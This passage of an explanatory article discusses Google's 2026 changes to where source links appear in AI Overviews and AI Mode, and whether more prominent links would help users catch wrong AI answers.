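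In October, Google announced that links within the text would appear more often and higher up (Deccan Chronicle, *Google Boosts News And Link Visibility in AI Mode*, 2026). It also expanded the rows of links that highlight users' preferred sources (Southern, *Google Puts Inline Links Higher In More AI Search Responses*, 2026). Not all of the October changes applied to both products. Google was also testing profiles of publishers and creators in AI Mode (Abu-Fadel, *Google adds more inline links across AI Search*, 2026).

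Data published the next month seemed to show links in AI Overviews moving down instead. *Google Pushing Links In AI Overviews Further Down The AI-Generated Answer* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that by November the first link within the text came in the first third of the answer about 50% of the time, down from more than 75% a few months earlier. Some of the data may predate the October change, or Google may not yet have applied it to every answer. Either way, an announcement that links are moving up does not alone establish where users will find them.

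Agarwal and Sen also want more prominent source links, mainly so that publishers get more visitors. In the interview with Seufert, Agarwal also suggested moving overviews to a less prominent place or letting users choose whether to open them. The experiment did not test any of these proposals. They might lead people to open more sources, but nobody knows whether those people would reject more wrong answers.

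Since December 2026, Google's Search Console has shown website owners how many clicks their pages get from AI Overviews and AI Mode, according to *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews & AI Mode* (Southern, 2026). A university could use these counts to see whether more people opened its page on weedkiller after Google moved the link, but not whether they had doubted the overview's claim about bees or what they believed after reading the page. Google could test that by showing people the same overviews with different link layouts, including some overviews with known errors, and then asking what they had concluded.
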